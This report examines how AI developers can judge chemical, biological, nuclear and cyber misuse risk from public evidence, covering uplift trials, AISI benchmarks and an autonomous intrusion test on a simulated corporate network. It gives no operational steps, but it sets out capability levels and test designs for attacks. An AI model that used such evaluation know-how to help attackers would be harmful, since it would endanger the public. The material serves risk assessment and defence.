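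Developers that release their weights cannot rely on a filter like Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which Anthropic can run because people use Claude through systems that the company controls. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter. For these developers, a government test before release is more valuable than a filter, because they cannot recall the weights if officials find a danger afterwards.

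Access also lasts only as long as officials are willing to provide it. The NRC has to tell plants what attack they must prepare for, because they could not otherwise comply with their licences. The NNSA and the NSA have no similar obligation to AI developers. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators when it decided they were not worth the cost, and another agency could make the same decision about an AI company. The company would keep any filter it had already built, but nobody would tell it when the warning signs the filter was based on were out of date. A written agreement could reduce that risk by stating how often the agency will update its advice, how much notice it will give before stopping, and what the company may publish in the meantime.

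## How far open evidence can replace secret evidence

A developer without cleared staff or an agreement with an agency can still build much of a risk assessment from published work. How much it can build depends on the kind of information it needs. Any competent laboratory can measure what a model does, but few people outside government can find out who wants to misuse it.

| Layer | Best open source | Main weakness |
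|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Published studies and test reports | They may cover old models or only some weapons |
| Likelihood and confidence | Specialists' estimates and counts of past attacks | Specialists can share the same mistake, and the counts omit secret plots |
| Evidence | Tests of models and trials with volunteers | The tasks are often harmless stand-ins |
| Reasoning | The methods that researchers publish | Few; outsiders can check each step |
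| Scenario detail | Imaginary attackers based on real ones | The next plotter may be different |
| Threshold | Thresholds that companies publish | A government may be using another one |

### What RAND could publish

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, responded to the same executive order as DHS with an openly published study, *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. The study covers how AI could create or worsen chemical and biological threats, and how to prevent that. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, on which DHS also had little to publish.

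An earlier RAND experiment better illustrates what open researchers can disclose and DHS did not. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. As Gupta and colleagues recount, the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (*p* = 0.64). If the model had made no difference at all, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models then available did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

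Because the number of teams is public, readers can see how little reassurance the trial's result offers. If seven teams worked without the model and eight with it, the trial could reliably detect an improvement only if it was at least about one and a half times the standard deviation, the typical spread between teams' scores. It would probably have missed a smaller but still worrying improvement. The public date also shows that the trial used models from summer 2023, so nobody should cite the result as evidence about a model released in 2026.

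Another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reached a much more alarming conclusion, arguing from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The models had improved since the earlier experiment, and the two projects also asked different questions. The experiment compared a model with internet search, whereas the paper gave examples of good guidance, which do not show how much of it the user could have found by searching. Because the methods are public, a developer can work out why the conclusions differ, which it could not do if two agencies had each released only a one-line conclusion.

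### AISI's results in chemistry and biology

Government testers can also publish detailed results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI gave models two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology, and compared their answers with those of people who had doctorates or equivalent experience. The biology experts scored 38%. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61% (0.38 × 1.6). On questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

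AISI also asked models to write protocols, step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and graded them out of ten. A protocol that scores below five lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI checked the grading by trying some of them in a laboratory.

In another study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This odds ratio could reflect very different success rates, such as 20% with only the internet and 54% with AI models, or 2% and about 9%.

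To prevent misuse, AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. It also chose not to compare named models or companies, and its charts mostly show the best score so far. A developer can therefore see when the leading models overtook the experts, but not whether its own model was among them, unless AISI tells it privately.

The finding closest to a real attack is also one of the least documented. AISI reports that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. Keen participants may both consult a model more often and work more carefully, so the link between use and success is weak evidence that the model helped. AISI says it wants to publish more of this research.

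### From harmless tasks to weapons

Many biological tests use benign proxies, harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. For example, AISI tests whether models can design plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. Models could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design, sometimes because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Anyone can read this result without learning how to make a weapon.

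To treat a proxy result as evidence of a threat, an analyst has to make several assumptions:

- The dangerous task needs the same skills as the proxy and no harder ones.
- The model helps as much with the dangerous task. This may be false if the developer has removed hazardous material from the training data. AISI cites early evidence that such filtering can suppress harmful abilities and leave benign ones intact.
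- The volunteers resemble real attackers in skill, patience and money.
- The skill in question is what holds attackers back.

An invented example shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose 10% of novices can grow a harmless virus with the internet alone, and 30% can with a model. A dangerous virus requires one more step, at which 90% fail with or without the model. The success rates are then 1% and 3%. The model still triples the chance of success, but the gain falls from 20 percentage points to two.

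Amazon's study shows why it is risky to rely on knowledge scores, since a model can match an expert's explanations and still add little to what a determined person could find. By one measure, Gupta and colleagues found expert-level instructions in plans for several types of weapon, but they confirmed a material improvement over internet search only for radiological weapons.

Proxies are more convincing for hacking than for biology. A test network can run the same software as a real company, while testers who use a harmless bacterium have to guess how it differs from a pathogen. Hacking tests still leave open whether the company's defences are as good as the test network's.

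### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test of three OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) names the models and reports how they did. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, had been under instructions since June to pause its public reports.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI range, which required a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in that network, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to *AI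 models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research computers.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

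GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate is very probably above 78%, though it may still be below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹²).

The US threshold for this kind of ability is classified. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results less than three weeks later (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A government can evidently name an American company's model, describe the test and release the success rate. The case for secrecy therefore has to rest on something narrower, such as the test questions, the software flaws involved or the threshold.

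Defenders need to know what the model can do without its safeguards, and for how little money, though someone could object that AISI has also advertised this to criminals. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. AISI also named only the fields that the models' methods drew on, which were protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. This tells defenders which skills were involved but would not let anyone repeat the attack.

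Much of what a developer would still like to know is missing because AISI did not test it. For example, AISI did not measure how much a model would help a human hacker. The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not apply to the public versions. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. Some Windows protections were disabled, and the software lacked recent security updates. A fault in the router let the models pose as computers already inside the network, which gave them a better start than AISI had intended. These conditions mostly made the task easier, but AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zorz explains that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the result.

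Published test conditions are especially useful when testers disagree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a separate evaluation in which the older Astra model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into "fully hardened" ones. AISI describes Zero Energy as a network with strong controls, so the two results seem to conflict. The router fault and disabled protections may explain the difference, or the two teams may set different standards for a hardened target.

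The two evaluations also complement each other. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra did better at attacking networks and exploiting flaws. Zero Energy had no security team to evade. A developer who reads both has reason to think that models have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, and could design its next test to check this.

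### A threshold in public

OpenAI has published the threshold it calls "Critical" for hacking. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when told only the overall goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in November, and AISI said its results supported the rating. Thesis9 explains that AISI's results bear mainly on the second criterion for that rating. A sceptic can reply that a network with a faulty router isn't well defended. Anyone can look up the wording of the criterion and join this argument, which they can't do with the US threshold because it is classified.

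OpenAI's wording still leaves a lot to judgement because it doesn't specify how many counts as "many" or how to measure "hardened". Another developer could adopt the same wording, run a similar test and reach a different answer, though it could at least identify which word caused the disagreement.

### Building an attacker from public material

Amazon's researchers used a search engine as their baseline for information, but they also needed a baseline for an attacker's skill. Gupta and colleagues worked with CBRN specialists to set educational limits based on published research and companies' safety frameworks. Under these limits, people planning a chemical attack needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in that subject. People planning nuclear theft needed no scientific training and could have taken at most two courses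 in nuclear science.

Each scenario involved an attack intended to cause 100 or more casualties. Participants received a character based on types of real attackers, with a life story, a path to extremism and a motive. A company can build all of this without secret material, and other researchers can copy it or test the effect of changing one limit. However, because the researchers supplied the motive, the trial can measure what such a person might achieve but not how many such people exist.

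Some probabilities cannot be measured by experiment, because nobody can release a pathogen to test whether police would respond in time. Researchers instead ask specialists to estimate them, a method called expert elicitation. In Amazon's study, a technical panel judged whether the science in each plan was accurate and complete, while an operational panel estimated the chance that security forces would stop the plot at each stage. The operational panel's estimates depend on what its members know about how the authorities catch plotters. If any of them learned this from secret cases, their estimates bring some secret evidence into an open study in a form that nobody can check.

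When specialists estimate the chance of success at each step of a plot, their errors multiply. Suppose they give each of four steps a 20% chance. The whole plot then has a chance of 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. If the true chance at each step is 40%, the plot's chance is about one in 40, which is 16 times higher. Asking more specialists does not correct this error if they all share the same mistaken belief about attackers.

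Companies, as well as governments, are responsible for gaps in open evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM, a reporting standard whose developers found that no company report on a model met all of the standard's criteria for chemical and biological tests. Companies could fill many of those gaps without any declassification.

### Intentions, failed plots and state programmes

Outsiders can learn something about hackers' intentions because victims notice attacks and report them. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming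 months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same in early November. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used software designed for testing defences and exploited weaknesses that were not new.

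A developer relying on public reports would therefore have learned of the change about two months after it began. That delay may be tolerable for hacking, where most attacks do limited damage and a company can tighten its safeguards after the first reports, but it would be much less tolerable for a pandemic.

The NCSC also publishes judgements about attackers, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of trends up to 2028. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. If "unlikely" has its usual meaning on the British probability yardstick, the NCSC sees a 25% to 35% chance of such a change. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, so its judgements may depend on secret evidence, although victims' reports would exist without that evidence.

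Biological attacks leave a much smaller public record. According to the training company AI CERTs, RAND counted 36 among 209,706 terrorist incidents over fifty years, or about one in 5,800. Amazon lists 89 biological plots, and attackers used an agent in only 23 of them. The two counts may cover different periods or define an attack differently, so a developer should check the periods and definitions before using either count to estimate a probability.

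Public records also omit plots that the authorities stopped quietly, but a developer can test whether these would change its decision. Amazon set its biological threshold at 26%, the historical success rate. Specialists estimated a 7% success rate for plans made with the model. It would take about 240 hidden failures, nearly three times the number of known plots, to lower the threshold to that level. The nuclear result is more sensitive to missing cases, because about 27 secret recoveries of stolen material would lower the threshold from 17% to the specialists' estimate of 8%.

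An agency could tell developers whether the number of secret plots is nearer to 20 or 200 without describing any of them. But the count would not explain why the plotters failed, and if a plot never reached a court or a newspaper, the explanation may exist only in an agency's files.

Intentions are harder to research than failures. An outsider can read what an extremist group publishes, but may not be able to tell a boast from a plan. A developer can see what people ask its own model, but not what they ask a competitor's model or an open model run on their own computers. A group that has quietly decided to make a weapon but has not yet tried may be visible only to an informant or someone reading its messages.

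Open research is weakest on state programmes. Governments hide them, and much of the equipment and science has civilian uses, so a purchase or a published paper seldom proves that a programme exists. Developers can read the public US judgement about such programmes but cannot check it. Access to secret evidence would not guarantee a right answer, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq showed.

A developer without access to classified findings can still test whether its model helps trained specialists with harmless versions of difficult work, and assume that some state employs such specialists and would use the model. It does not need to know which state. However, it cannot learn from these tests where a particular programme is stuck, and therefore whether its model would provide the help that programme lacks.
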